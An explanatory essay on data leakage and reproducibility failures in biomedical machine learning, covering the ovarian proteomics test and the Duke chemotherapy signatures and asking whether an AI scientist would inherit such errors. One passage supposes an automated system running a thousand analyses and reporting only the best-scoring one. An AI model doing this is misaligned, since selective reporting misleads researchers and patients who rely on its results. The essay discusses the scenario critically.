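# Reproducibility failures in machine learning for biology, and whether an AI scientist would inherit them

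## What counts as a reproducible result, and how does data leakage produce a false one?

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. In biology, the examples are usually patients, tissue samples or molecules, and the rule predicts something about them, such as whether a tumour will respond to a drug or whether two proteins bind. Since about 2002, researchers have reported that models built this way can diagnose cancer from blood, choose chemotherapy for individual patients and find microbes inside tumours. Some results of this kind have held up, but others failed when someone redid the analysis or tested the model on new patients.

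Data leakage is a frequent cause of these collapses. It occurs when a model's measured performance benefits from information the model would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews of errors from 17 research fields, and leakage figured in every one. It requires no fraud, and readers of a paper can rarely spot it because, as *bioLeak* (2026) notes, it can inflate a score considerably while leaving little trace in the usual summary of a model.

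An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several stages of research itself, such as forming hypotheses, analysing data and writing up results. It learns from the published literature and reuses its data and methods, so it might also inherit the errors in that literature. To judge whether it does, we need to know fairly exactly what those errors are.

### Training, testing and cross-validation

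Suppose a hospital has stored tissue from 100 cancer patients and knows which of them relapsed. Each patient has a list of measurements, called features, and a known outcome, called the label. A simple model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a relapse if the sum exceeds a cut-off. Training means adjusting the weights and the cut-off until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The patients whose data are used in training form the training set.

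A close match on the training set is weak evidence that a model will work on new data. A model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. Researchers call this overfitting. Simon points out in *Myths about the Development and Validation of Predictive Classifiers* that when there are more genes than patients, some choice of genes and weights will always classify the training patients perfectly.

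The remedy is to hold back some patients as a test set and score the finished model on them. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) says the test samples must stay inaccessible until every detail of the model is settled, including the choice of genes. Simon's example of good practice is an international study of large-cell lymphoma. Its investigators tried several kinds of predictor on two-thirds of the samples and agreed on one fully specified model. Only then did they use the remaining third to test it, and they made no adjustments afterwards.

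Small studies can hardly spare a third of their patients for testing, so most use cross-validation. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of course notes, describes the procedure. Researchers divide the patients into k groups, or folds, commonly ten. They set one fold aside, train the model on the others, and count its errors on the first. They repeat this until each fold has been set aside once, then average the results. In the extreme version, leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold holds one patient.

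Ten-fold cross-validation trains ten models and discards them all. The model that researchers publish is an eleventh, trained on all the patients. The error rate therefore describes a procedure for building models, as Simon stresses, and it is accurate only if the analysts repeat every step that uses the data from scratch within each fold. If they select the genes once, at the start, using all the patients, they have cross-validated only the steps that came after.

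### Why omics data breed chance patterns

Omics technologies measure thousands of molecules at once, including genes (genomics), RNA (transcriptomics) and proteins (proteomics). The first in wide medical use was the DNA microarray, a chip that measures the activity of several thousand genes in a tissue sample. Classical statistics was developed for data with many subjects and a few measurements on each. According to *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002), microarray studies instead typically had between 10 and 100 tissue samples and measured thousands of genes in each.

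When a study tests thousands of genes, many can appear linked to a disease by chance. If researchers compare sick and healthy patients on 5,000 genes that have nothing to do with the disease, about 250 will pass the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, and about five will pass a threshold of one in a thousand. Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003) warned of such spurious differences in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*. They added that many investigators were running the available software without knowing the pitfalls, because there were too few experienced biostatisticians.

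A single gene that looks predictive by chance would do limited harm. But researchers compound these chance results when they combine the best-looking genes into a signature, a set of molecular measurements whose joint pattern supposedly predicts a disease or an outcome.

Larger studies reduce this problem but don't remove batch effects, which are differences between samples caused by when, where or how a laboratory processed them rather than by biology. If a laboratory processes all the cancer samples in March and all the healthy ones in June, a model can score very well by detecting the month. Cross-validation will not expose this, because the same difference is present in every fold, and ten times as many patients would only make it easier to learn. In *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology*, Eid et al. examined three biomedical applications and found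 previously unnoticed biases, along with much poorer performance on new datasets. They concluded that, in general, models learn mainly from such biases when the data contain too little real signal. This is a concern for omics, where signals are normally weak.

### A signature made of noise

A worked example shows how large the effect of leakage can be. An analyst has data on 50 patients, split equally into "responders" and "non-responders". Each patient has 5,000 "genes", which are just random numbers drawn from the same bell curve. The genes have no connection with the groups, so no rule can do better than 50% on new patients. The analyst ranks the genes by how strongly they differ between the groups, using all 50 patients, and keeps the top ten. The analyst then cross-validates a rule built on those ten.

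The usual yardstick for the difference on a single gene is the t value, the gap between the two group averages divided by the uncertainty of that gap. Ten genes out of 5,000 are the top 0.2%, and with 50 patients chance pushes 0.2% of t values beyond about 3.3 in one direction or the other. Each chosen gene therefore has a t value of roughly 3.3 or more. Dividing out the group sizes turns this into a standardised difference d, which is the gap between the groups measured in standard deviations of the patients within a group:

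d = t × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 3.3 × 0.283 ≈ 0.93

On one gene the groups overlap heavily at that distance. Now add the ten genes together, flipping the sign of those that run lower in responders. The gap between the groups grows tenfold. The random scatter grows only by √10, because the ten genes fluctuate independently and partly cancel. The combined difference is

D = √10 × 0.93 ≈ 2.95

or about 3 standard deviations. With a cut-off halfway between the groups, each group's average sits about 1.5 standard deviations on the correct side of it, and 93% of a bell curve lies on that side. The apparent accuracy is about 93%, and the truth is 50%.

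Cross-validation does not prevent this. When the analyst sets a patient aside, that patient's data have already helped choose the model's ten genes, which were selected because they separate these 50 people. The correct procedure is to choose ten genes again within each fold, using only the training patients. Those genes would separate the training patients just as well but fail on the others, and the estimate would be near 50%.

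The 93% figure is approximate. It assumes that all ten genes sit exactly at the entry threshold, but most lie above it, which makes the figure too low. It also treats the weights and the cut-off as exact, but each fold has to estimate them from fewer than 50 patients, which makes the figure too high. Real genes rise and fall together in groups, so combining ten of them would reduce scatter less than combining ten independent genes. With only 50 patients, the figure would also vary by several percentage points from one set of random numbers to the next.

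Simulations nevertheless support this. Simon reports one that he, Radmacher and colleagues ran with 20 random profiles of 6,000 genes, ten profiles to a class. When they tested the classification rule on the same profiles used to train it, 98.2% of the simulated datasets showed no errors. When they cross-validated only after choosing the genes, 90.2% still showed none. When they moved gene selection inside the cross-validation, the median rose to 11 errors out of 20, about what guessing would give. Simon's *Myths* slides describe such a rule as built from the ten genes that differ most between the classes. With 20 profiles and ten genes, the formulas above give about a 91% chance of a perfect score, close to the simulated 90.2%.

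The Stanford notes give an error of 3% for a version with 200 people and 1,000 random genes, of which 20 are chosen. That looks too low, as the same arithmetic gives an error nearer 20%, but the proper procedure again raises it to about 50%. The mistake is more misleading when the ratio of genes to patients is higher, and 1,000 genes for 200 people is a low ratio for omics.

Ambroise and McLachlan showed the effect on two real datasets that were widely used at the time: 62 colon samples (40 tumours and 22 normal tissues) with 2,000 genes, and 72 leukaemia samples of two types with 7,129 genes. Earlier papers had reported near-perfect classification from two or three genes. When the genes were chosen using all samples, a three-gene rule misclassified 6.5% of the colon samples and none of the leukaemia samples. When the genes were chosen inside the cross-validation, the error rates rose to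 about 15% and 5%. Ambroise and McLachlan then randomly shuffled the colon labels twenty times, to remove any real relationship between the genes and the labels. The leaky procedure still gave an error close to zero for a set of 128 genes. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, about what guessing yields when the two groups are of unequal size.

A rule that correctly classifies 85% of colon samples and 95% of leukaemia samples has plainly learned something about the biology. Leakage made these two good results look perfect, but it also produced an apparent signal in the shuffled data, where there was none. The leaky score alone can't be used to tell which has happened.

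The correct error estimate does not always get the attention, even when it is reported. Simon describes a well-known breast cancer study that tried to predict which patients would develop metastases. Among the 44 women who stayed free of disease, the improper error estimate was 27% and the proper one was 41%. The investigators reported both, but they gave the proper estimate only in the supplementary results on a website.

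### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Suppose the analyst publishes the noise signature in good faith, with all the data and code. Anyone who runs the code on the same data will get exactly 93%. The result is computationally reproducible, meaning that the same data and code give the same answer. The National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes this from replication, which means getting a consistent result on the same scientific question from different data. The result will not replicate, because the signature will be right only half the time when another hospital applies it to its own patients.

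A model may replicate without meeting the further requirement of generalisation, which is accurate prediction on cases unlike those in the training set. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia models that were trained on images from one hospital and failed on images from another, because the hospitals produced their images in slightly different ways. Testing on new patients at the original hospital would not have revealed this weakness.

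Replication has a trap of its own. Imagine that the second hospital, instead of applying the published signature, repeats the whole published procedure on its own 50 patients: rank all the genes, keep ten, cross-validate. It will get about 93% again, with ten different genes. Two independent teams now report that gene activity predicts response with better than 90% accuracy, and both are looking at noise. What has to travel to the new data is the finished model, with its genes, weights and cut-off fixed. (The change of genes would not by itself give the game away. Ambroise and McLachlan found that repeating the selection on part of the same samples generally turns up a largely different set, and Simon's slides reject agreement between gene lists as a test of a predictor's accuracy.)

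Researchers define "reproducible" in different ways, which causes some confusion. *A critical moment in machine learning in medicine* divides reproducibility into technical, statistical and conceptual kinds, the last being close to replication. *Identifying and Overcoming Threats to Reproducibility, Replicability, Robustness, and Generalizability*, written for microbiome researchers, adds robustness, which means that a result holds when a different method is used on the same samples. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* rejects equating reproducibility with rerunning the code. Kapoor and Narayanan are stricter than most and count a finding as reproducible only if the data and code are available and the analysis is correct. They explain on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* that if rerunning the code were enough, a result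 that rests on a bug would pass.

Kapoor and Narayanan found a good example in political science, where they examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that had complete code and data available. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the same four that claimed a large advantage for complex machine-learning models over logistic regression, a statistical method several decades old. Logistic regression was the baseline, a simple method that a new model must beat to show that it has learned something more. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage vanished in three of the papers. In the fourth, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Sharing code and data had not prevented the errors, but it allowed Kapoor and Narayanan to find them, which is the better argument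 for sharing.

A failure of this kind does not prove the underlying claim false. According to the Princeton page, it means either that the evidence falls short or that the claim holds in narrower circumstances than originally stated. For example, researchers may still find a gene signature for drug response after a paper with data leakage has reported one.

### The eight types of leakage

Gene selection on the full dataset is one mistake among several. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into three families with eight types in all.

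| Family | Type | Example in biology |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | A team scores a gene signature on the same patients that trained it |
| | Joint pre-processing | A team copies samples of a rare tumour to balance the groups and splits the data afterwards, so copies of one sample land on both sides |
| | Joint feature selection | A team chooses the genes from all patients, as in the noise example |
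| | Duplicates | A merged public dataset contains one tumour profile twice, once in the training set and once in the test set |
| Illegitimate features | Illegitimate features (a single type) | A model predicts high blood pressure from, among other things, the patient's use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Test set unlike the cases the claim is about | Temporal leakage | A model meant to forecast next winter's influenza strains trains on recent sequences and faces a test on older ones |
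| | Dependence between training and test samples | A study claims to predict mutations in new patients, but images from the same patient fall on both sides of the split |
| | Sampling bias | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases, which are the hardest |

The examples about blood-pressure drugs, images from the same patient and borderline autism come from published studies that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, and the others are illustrations.

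Researchers can prevent most mistakes in separating training and test data by splitting the data first and doing everything else within the training set. Some of these mistakes matter much more than others. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, deliberately made five of them across eight datasets and compared each with a clean run on the same split. Choosing features on all the data raised the AUC by 1.9 percentage points on average, and copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set raised it by 1.5. Rescaling measurements with averages from the whole dataset, or filling in missing values with its medians, changed next to nothing. The harmful mistakes let the model benefit from the test labels or the test cases themselves, whereas an average over all patients contains almost no information about who is ill.

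Leakage can inflate scores by much more than two points under less favorable conditions than Sharma's. On half of Sharma's datasets, a clean model already scored above 0.98, which left little room for inflation, and the datasets had at most a few hundred features each. With 5,000 genes and 50 patients, careless gene selection adds 43 points of accuracy. The reassuring result on missing values does not hold everywhere either. The error in one of the four faulty civil war papers was filling in the missing values of its training and test data together.

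No such discipline catches an illegitimate feature, because whether a feature is legitimate depends on what the prediction is for. A patient's prescription for blood-pressure drugs is valid data, but it is useless in a screening test meant to find people who don't know they have high blood pressure. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) measured the effect for a disease that doctors diagnose from a few laboratory values. Models without leaky features reached an accuracy of 92.5% to 97.5%. When the features included the measurements that define the disease, every model reached 98.75% or more. These models had reconstructed the diagnostic rule, so a doctor with the same measurements would not need them. Because the gain in accuracy is only a few points, a reader who sees 99% in an abstract has to know how doctors diagnose kidney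 disease to tell whether anything went wrong.

The same split can be sound for one purpose and leaky for another, depending on whether the test set matches the claim. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 short recordings of brain activity from 30 people. If the model is meant to work on further recordings from those 30 people, a random split of the recordings is fair. If it is meant to work on new people, the study has 30 independent cases, not 600, and all of one person's recordings must stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model can do well by recognising the person. Repeating a bad split many times does not help, and Baygin and colleagues point out that it can do harm, because every repetition contains the same flaw and the consistent scores look trustworthy. The same problem arises with related proteins when members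 of one family fall on both sides of the split.

Kapoor and Narayanan count this last family, sampling bias in the test set, as leakage because it has the same cause, a spurious link between features and outcome, and the same effect, an inflated score. They acknowledge that earlier authors did not class it this way, and a test set that leaves out the borderline cases has not leaked anything in the everyday sense. They distinguish it from an ordinary failure to generalise by what the researchers claimed. A team that tests its model at one hospital and claims success at that hospital has made no error, even if the model fails elsewhere. If the team claims that the model works for patients in general, the same test is leakage. Because the difference depends on how a paper words its conclusions, an AI system that reads only the abstract will often lack the information to tell the two apart.

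### Four routes of inheritance

Inheritance here means that an AI scientist takes on errors from earlier research. An AI scientist can do this in four ways, and it could inherit the noise signature through any of them.

The most obvious way for an AI scientist to inherit reproducibility failures is by learning false findings from the literature. The paper on the signature states that ten named genes predict response to a drug, and an AI scientist that has learned from the paper may treat this as known and build its next hypothesis on it. Kapoor and Narayanan cite evidence that findings that fail to replicate are cited more often than those that replicate, and journals' preference for positive results adds to the imbalance. A system that took frequent mention as a sign of reliability would therefore tend to favor the less reliable findings.

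Flawed data and benchmarks can mislead even a system that doesn't rely on published claims. A benchmark is a shared dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. If its files contain duplicates or a batch effect, or if its official split puts samples from one patient in both the training and test sets, a faultless analysis will still produce an inflated score. Seven of the 22 reviews that Kapoor and Narayanan collected found errors even in work on standard datasets, often because no one had specified how to split the data or which measure to report.

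An AI scientist can inherit faulty methods by imitating published work. If it learned to write analysis code from published examples, it will have seen many that choose the genes before cross-validating. Simon wrote in 2003 that numerous articles in the most prominent journals made invalid claims for this reason, and that some of them came from methodologists. In a modelling contest, competitors can't misuse the test data because the organisers withhold it. In ordinary research, the scientist has the whole dataset from the start, which Kapoor and Narayanan regard as a common source of leakage. An AI scientist that receives a complete data file is in the same position.

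The remaining route to a false result is post-hoc selection, which means running many analyses and reporting the one that scored best on the test data. This can happen even when the source papers and datasets are sound and no single analysis contains an error. Suppose 100 models are all worthless, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and each guesses independently on a test set of 50 patients. The best of them will score about 68%. With 1,000 models, the best will score about 73%. If the best model were tested again on patients not used in the comparison, it would score about 50%. A doctoral student might try a few dozen variants during a project, while an automated system can run a thousand overnight, and if its instructions or training favour impressive findings, it is more likely to report the best score.

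## Why did the early omics tests for cancer fail?

The noise signature went wrong in the analysis, but much of the damage in the two best-documented failures of early cancer omics came from the order in which a laboratory ran its blood samples and from errors in the labels of data files. The first failure was a blood test for ovarian cancer that appeared in 2002. In the second, doctors at Duke University chose chemotherapy for patients using gene signatures that outside statisticians could not reproduce.

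### A blood test for ovarian cancer

More than 80% of ovarian cancers are diagnosed at a late stage, when about 35% of patients survive for five years, compared with more than 90% at stage I. Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002), mainly from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Cancer Institute (NCI), reported in *The Lancet* that a pattern of blood proteins could reveal the disease even at stage I.

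The team measured the proteins by mass spectrometry. A technician puts blood serum on a coated chip that holds some kinds of protein and lets others wash away. A laser then knocks the remaining molecules loose and gives them an electric charge, and an electric field drives them down a tube, where the lighter ones arrive first. The resulting spectrum records the strength of the signal at about 15,000 values of mass divided by charge (m/z). The team looked for a pattern in the spectra that separated sick women from healthy ones, and did not try to identify the proteins, which the spectra don't identify on their own.

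The training set held 50 women with ovarian cancer and 50 without. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, started from hundreds of random sets of five to 20 m/z values. It kept the sets that best separated the two groups and recombined them until one set of five values separated the groups perfectly. The team then tested this pattern on 116 other samples, concealing the diagnoses from the operators. The pattern flagged all 50 cancers, 18 of them at stage I, and cleared 63 of the 66 women without cancer. Its sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was therefore 100%, and its specificity (the share of cancer-free women cleared) was 95%.

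Even at face value, the test was not yet accurate enough for screening. Of the women with a positive result, 94% had cancer, but only because cancer patients made up 50 of the 116 women tested. Petricoin and colleagues estimated that about one in 2,500 women in the population likely to be screened had the disease. At that frequency, the same false-positive rate would produce about 114 false alarms for every real case. They acknowledged that general screening would need near-perfect accuracy.

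The design looked sound, however, with a separate test set and masked diagnoses. The team posted its spectra online, followed by two more datasets. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, used all three datasets to check the result in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* (2004). They wrote that they would probably have supported publication of the first dataset. Dataset 2 came from the same 216 blood samples, run on a different type of chip. Dataset 3 used the second chip type on new samples from 162 women with cancer and 91 without.

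The patterns found in one dataset did not work in the other. The five m/z values reported for dataset 2 left cancers and controls thoroughly mixed in dataset 3. A single value, m/z 435.46, correctly classified 238 of the 253 samples in dataset 3 but failed to separate the groups in dataset 2. Poor calibration was part of the problem. The same peaks were more than 1% apart in the two datasets, although the instrument's stated accuracy was 0.1%, and the posted m/z values matched the factory settings used before calibration. Even after correction for this offset, the patterns did not work across datasets.

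Dataset 1 had a different problem. Its 66 cancer-free women included 17 with other illnesses, such as fibroids or arthritis, and the algorithm had put 16 of these 17 in a separate group, neither cancer nor healthy. When Baggerly and colleagues plotted the spectra, those from the women with other illnesses looked very like dataset 2 and unlike the rest of dataset 1. They checked whether someone had posted the wrong files, but none of the spectra were numerically identical. The most likely explanation is that the laboratory changed its procedure, perhaps the type of chip, before it had finished the first experiment. The separate group, which had looked like a sign of how finely the method could distinguish diseases, may therefore reflect that change. The *Lancet* paper, however, had stated that cases and controls were run intermingled on the same chips.

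In dataset 3, two m/z values, 2.79 and 245.2, perfectly separated the women with cancer from the controls among all 253 women. The signal at 2.79 cannot be a protein, since even the lightest amino acid has a mass of about 75. Signals that low come from the instrument and from the chemical that absorbs the laser's energy. If this noise differs consistently between cancers and controls, it helps to separate them, so the search tends to select it. Petricoin and colleagues had expected their search to remove noise because it would not help to separate the groups, but that is true only of random noise.

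### Batch effects and confounding

A batch effect on its own merely makes measurements less precise. It creates a false result when it is confounded with the disease, meaning that the batches line up with the groups under comparison. Suppose a laboratory measures one m/z value in 50 controls and 50 cancer patients, and the disease has no effect on it. Women measured on the same day differ from one another with a standard deviation of one unit, and the machine reads three units higher on Tuesday than on Monday. The gap between the group averages is then

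observed gap = disease effect + drift × (share of cancers run on Tuesday − share of controls run on Tuesday)

If the laboratory runs every control on Monday and every cancer sample on Tuesday, the bracket equals 1 and the gap is three units. This is three standard deviations, about the separation that gave the noise signature its 93% accuracy. If the laboratory runs the samples in random order, about half of each group falls on each day, so the bracket is close to zero and the drift only adds scatter. If it runs 80% of the cancer samples and 20% of the controls on Tuesday, and the rest on Monday, the spurious gap is 1.8 units.

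In the mixed case, an analyst who knows the run dates can compare cancers with controls from the same day. When confounding is complete, no day includes both, so the analyst can measure only the sum of the disease effect and the drift. Subtracting the difference between days then removes any real disease effect along with the drift.

Neither cross-validation nor a held-out test set from the same batches helps with this problem. Hiding the diagnoses prevents operators from deliberately treating the samples differently, but it does not stop the instrument from drifting. Running the samples in random order would prevent the problem, and testing on samples collected and measured by another laboratory would probably reveal it.

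The original team rejected the charge of bias in a 2004 rebuttal, which Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) answered point by point in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*. The team objected that m/z 2.79 lay outside the calibrated range, that little-known small molecules might explain the separation, and that it had mixed cases and controls at random. But by December 2004 the team had stated on its website that it did not randomise the samples in dataset 3, so that it could evaluate a robot that prepared them. In a later experiment, the team ran all the control samples before any of the cancer samples on a more precise instrument, which began to fail partway through. The team replied that it had planned this order and had never claimed otherwise.

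In *Importance of communication between producers and consumers of publicly available experimental data*, Liotta, Lowenthal and colleagues (2005) complained more broadly that the posted files came from ongoing experiments, and that outsiders risked misinterpreting them without consulting the researchers who had produced the data. According to MDedge's *Controversy Erupts Over Proteomics Studies*, Petricoin and Liotta also said they had deliberately changed the process between datasets and would have been surprised if the spectra had stayed the same.

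That is a reasonable explanation of why a pattern might not carry over, but it also means that these datasets cannot be used to show that any pattern does. It also doesn't explain the perfect separation at m/z 2.79 within a single dataset. Zhu and colleagues at Stony Brook seemed to have found a pattern that carried over, because 18 m/z values they chose in dataset 2 separated dataset 3 perfectly. But Baggerly and colleagues found that 18 values picked at random do almost as well, because dataset 3 is so easy to classify. At 13 of Zhu's 18 values, the signal was higher in cancers in one dataset but higher in controls in the other, which should not happen with a real marker of cancer.

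Meanwhile Correlogic, the company that had written the software, was developing a commercial test called OvaCheck on a different mass spectrometer. According to *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), an inquiry by the US Institute of Medicine, two large laboratory chains planned to market the test in 2004, before anyone had published a validation study. The FDA's *Letter to Correlogic Systems, Inc* (2004) records that the company had asked the agency to use its discretion not to regulate the test. The FDA decided that the test needed its oversight, and OvaCheck never went on sale. Baggerly told MDedge that using blood proteins to detect ovarian cancer might well work, but that these data could not show it.

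### The Duke chemotherapy signatures

Only about 70% of ovarian cancer patients respond to the standard first chemotherapy, and doctors would like to know in advance which ones will. In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a prediction method in *Nature Medicine*. It used the NCI-60, a panel of 60 human tumour cell lines on which the US National Cancer Institute tests cancer drugs. The institute publishes the results, so the method, if it worked, could predict patients' responses to almost any chemotherapy in use.

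For a given drug, the team picked the cell lines that the drug harmed most and least. It then found the genes whose activity differed most between these sensitive and resistant lines. Finally, it trained a model on those genes and applied the model to the gene activity of patients' tumours, assuming that a tumour resembling the sensitive cell lines would respond to the drug. The team reported success with seven drugs, and by August 2009 the paper had 212 citations.

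Doctors at MD Anderson wanted to use the method and asked Baggerly and Coombes to look into it. The two could not reproduce the published results from the published data. *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes how they worked backwards from figures and gene lists to infer what the Duke team had done, a procedure they call forensic bioinformatics.

The 45 measurements in the published signature for the drug cisplatin did not separate sensitive from resistant cell lines. When Baggerly and Coombes replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the data table, the two groups separated clearly. They then tried different combinations of cell lines until the Duke software reproduced the published figure exactly. The software's gene list matched 41 of the 45 published entries once each was shifted by one row, which meant the paper had named the wrong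 genes. Such a shift can happen when one file has a header row and another does not.

The shift did not explain the other four entries. They belonged to three genes, ERCC1, ERCC4 and FANCM, which the cisplatin paper had singled out because their known role in DNA repair made the signature biologically plausible. The software had not selected any of them. Two of the four entries could not have come from the data, because the chip used in the experiment did not include them.

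Reversed labels were potentially the most dangerous error, because they turn a recommendation into its opposite. For doxorubicin, the 2006 paper reported a test on samples from 122 patients, 23 sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant. In the leukaemia data it cited as its source, 94 were sensitive and 28 resistant. Baggerly and Coombes matched the numbers in the training file to the original cell lines and found that those labels were reversed too. The cell line NCI/ADR-RES, named for its resistance to adriamycin (another name for doxorubicin), was labelled sensitive. Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. An AI scientist that downloaded these data could have analysed them without error and still have recommended the drug to the wrong patients.

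Some of the problems were easy to spot. A 2009 paper on the drug temozolomide printed the figure from the cisplatin paper. Another study, of drug combinations in breast cancer, included a signature for cyclophosphamide, which has no direct effect on cell lines because the body must first convert it into its active form. That study reported an AUC of 0.943 for cyclophosphamide, but Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348, which is worse than guessing. The 2006 paper calculated the probability of response to a four-drug combination by adding the probabilities for each drug and subtracting their product. With four probabilities of 50%, this gives 194%, while the standard formula for independent events gives 94%.

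Potti and Nevins had replied in 2007 to a first, shorter critique. They conceded that the rows had shifted but said this affected only the printed gene lists, since the model works from the training data. That is a good answer in principle, because a misprinted list does not spoil a correct prediction. They also argued that their critics had used a different procedure to choose cell lines, that the leukaemia labels were accurate, and that the method had since worked on more patients, some of them in blinded tests. The critics had objected that the model was built using training and test data together. Potti and Nevins answered that this did no harm because it did not use information about patients' responses.

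After defending its labels, the Duke team published a correction in 2008 and replaced the doxorubicin file. The new file had 95 rows but only 80 distinct samples, and it listed six of them as both sensitive and resistant. At least 29 samples that the original leukaemia researchers had classed as sensitive were listed only as resistant. When Baggerly and Coombes carried out the whole procedure without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance. In *Reproducibility of Chemopredictors from Cell Lines* (2009), they posted the code and data for their reanalysis, which ran in about seven and a half minutes on a laptop.

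### Trials, retractions and the finding of misconduct

By then the signatures were guiding treatment. Duke had opened three trials in 2007 and 2008. According to the Institute of Medicine, one enrolled 56 patients with breast cancer, and the other two enrolled 47 and 24 patients with lung cancer. No one had reported testing the cisplatin signature on lung tumours before a lung cancer trial used it. In March 2008, Potti himself told the NCI that it was probably premature to assign patients using the test for pemetrexed, the drug whose labels Baggerly and Coombes found reversed. A trial that assigned patients this way had been open since October 2007.

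Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, after the NCI raised concerns, and commissioned an external review. During the review, the Duke team posted new data on 59 ovarian tumours it had used to validate the cisplatin signature. Baggerly (2025), in *The Importance of Reproducibility in High-Throughput Biology*, recalls that 43of the samples had the wrong labels and the other 16 had scrambled gene names. He and Coombes sent this finding to Duke and the NCI in November. The reviewers' report, which the two men later obtained through a freedom-of-information request, did not mention it, and the trials restarted in February 2010. In July, more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to the NCI's director to object. Duke suspended the trials again that month and later ended them.

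The retractions began in 2010 with the cisplatin paper, and the *Nature Medicine* paper followed in January 2011. Duke surveyed 162 investigators involved in 40 papers that Potti had co-authored, and expected to retract about two-thirds of the papers in whole or in part. None of the investigators had asked questions or called for a retraction before Duke contacted them. The Institute of Medicine also found that a genomics institute had run the trials outside the cancer centre's usual supervision. The committee that judged the trials' scientific merit had apparently relied on the papers' acceptance by journals.

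Baggerly and Coombes had presented the problems as simple errors, hidden by poor documentation. In November 2015, however, the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct inquiries in federally funded health research, found that Potti had committed research misconduct, which he neither admitted nor denied. The finding doesn't establish which of the errors were deliberate. The shifted rows look like an honest mistake, because they gained the team nothing and made its gene lists wrong. The reversed labels are harder to judge. For paclitaxel and doxorubicin, a 2006 figure and a 2008 figure show the sensitive and resistant cell lines in opposite roles, yet both papers reported that the signatures predicted response. Models trained on opposite labels would make opposite predictions, so unless the mistake was only in the figures, at least one of the results could not have come from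 the analysis described. In the ovarian case, by contrast, Baggerly and colleagues attributed the problems to experimental design and analysis, and they were able to criticize the work because the ovarian team had shared its data.

### Two wider tests

Baggerly calls the Duke case pathological, so it is a poor guide to how well ordinary papers would hold up under the same scrutiny. In *Repeatability of Published Microarray Gene Expression Analyses*, Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues (2009) had teams of analysts try to redo one table or figure from each of 18 articles published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006, using the published data and description. The teams reproduced two, reproduced six partly or with discrepancies, and could not reproduce ten. The usual obstacle was missing data, even though, as Baggerly and Coombes note, the journal already required authors to deposit their raw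 data. The ten results may still be true, but no outsider could have checked them, and the Duke errors persisted for years under the same conditions.

By 2011, many papers had reported that a set of genes (a "signature"), often linked to a particular biological process, predicted survival in breast cancer, and had taken this as evidence that the process drives the disease. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested this reasoning by comparing 47 published signatures with random sets of the same number of genes. Of the 47, 28 did not predict outcome significantly better than random sets, and 11 did worse than the typical random set. A signature derived from the effect of laughter after a meal was a statistically significant predictor, as were more than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes.

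Breast tumours differ in how fast their cells divide, and fast-dividing tumours tend to have worse outcomes. The activity of many genes rises or falls with the rate of division, so almost any large set of genes partly reflects that rate. When Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for a group of genes that track cell division, nearly all of the association with outcome disappeared for both published and random signatures.

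Unlike the noise signature, a signature of the kind Venet and colleagues studied may predict survival well at another hospital even if the claim about its biology has no support. Replication would not reveal the mistake, because the error was in the significance test, which compared the signature with no association when it should have compared it with random sets of genes.

### Signatures that reached the clinic

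Some gene-expression tests succeeded. The Institute of Medicine examined six omics tests that were on sale in 2012, and five of them measure gene activity. Oncotype DX and MammaPrint estimate the risk that breast cancer will return, Tissue of Origin helps identify where a cancer started, AlloMap monitors heart transplant patients for rejection, and Corus CAD assesses coronary artery disease. The sixth, OVA1, measures five blood proteins and helps judge whether a known pelvic mass is cancerous. Its developers started with mass spectrometry but abandoned it because the readings were not reproducible enough for routine use. Among patients assessed by doctors who were not cancer specialists, OVA1 found 88% of cancers and cleared only 51% of the women without cancer, far from the figures in the 2002 *Lancet* paper.

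The developers of Oncotype DX worked differently. They chose 16 cancer-related genes from 250 candidates by looking for those that predicted recurrence in all three of their patient groups, 447 women in total, and added five reference genes. They fixed the formula and the cut-offs, and signed a protocol in August 2003, before they measured the genes in stored tumour tissue from 668 other women. An independent trial organisation kept the patients' outcomes from the company until it had handed over its measurements. The score predicted recurrence in these women and deaths from breast cancer in a second group of patients, although a smaller study of 149 women found no association with recurrence.

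Predicting recurrence does not by itself show who can safely skip chemotherapy. To find out, the NCI started TAILORx, a randomised trial of more than 10,000 women, in 2006. In 2018, Sparano and colleagues reported that women with mid-range scores did about as well on hormone therapy alone as on hormone therapy plus chemotherapy, though some women aged 50 or under still benefited from chemotherapy.

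## How did a classifier detect cancer from microbes that were not there?

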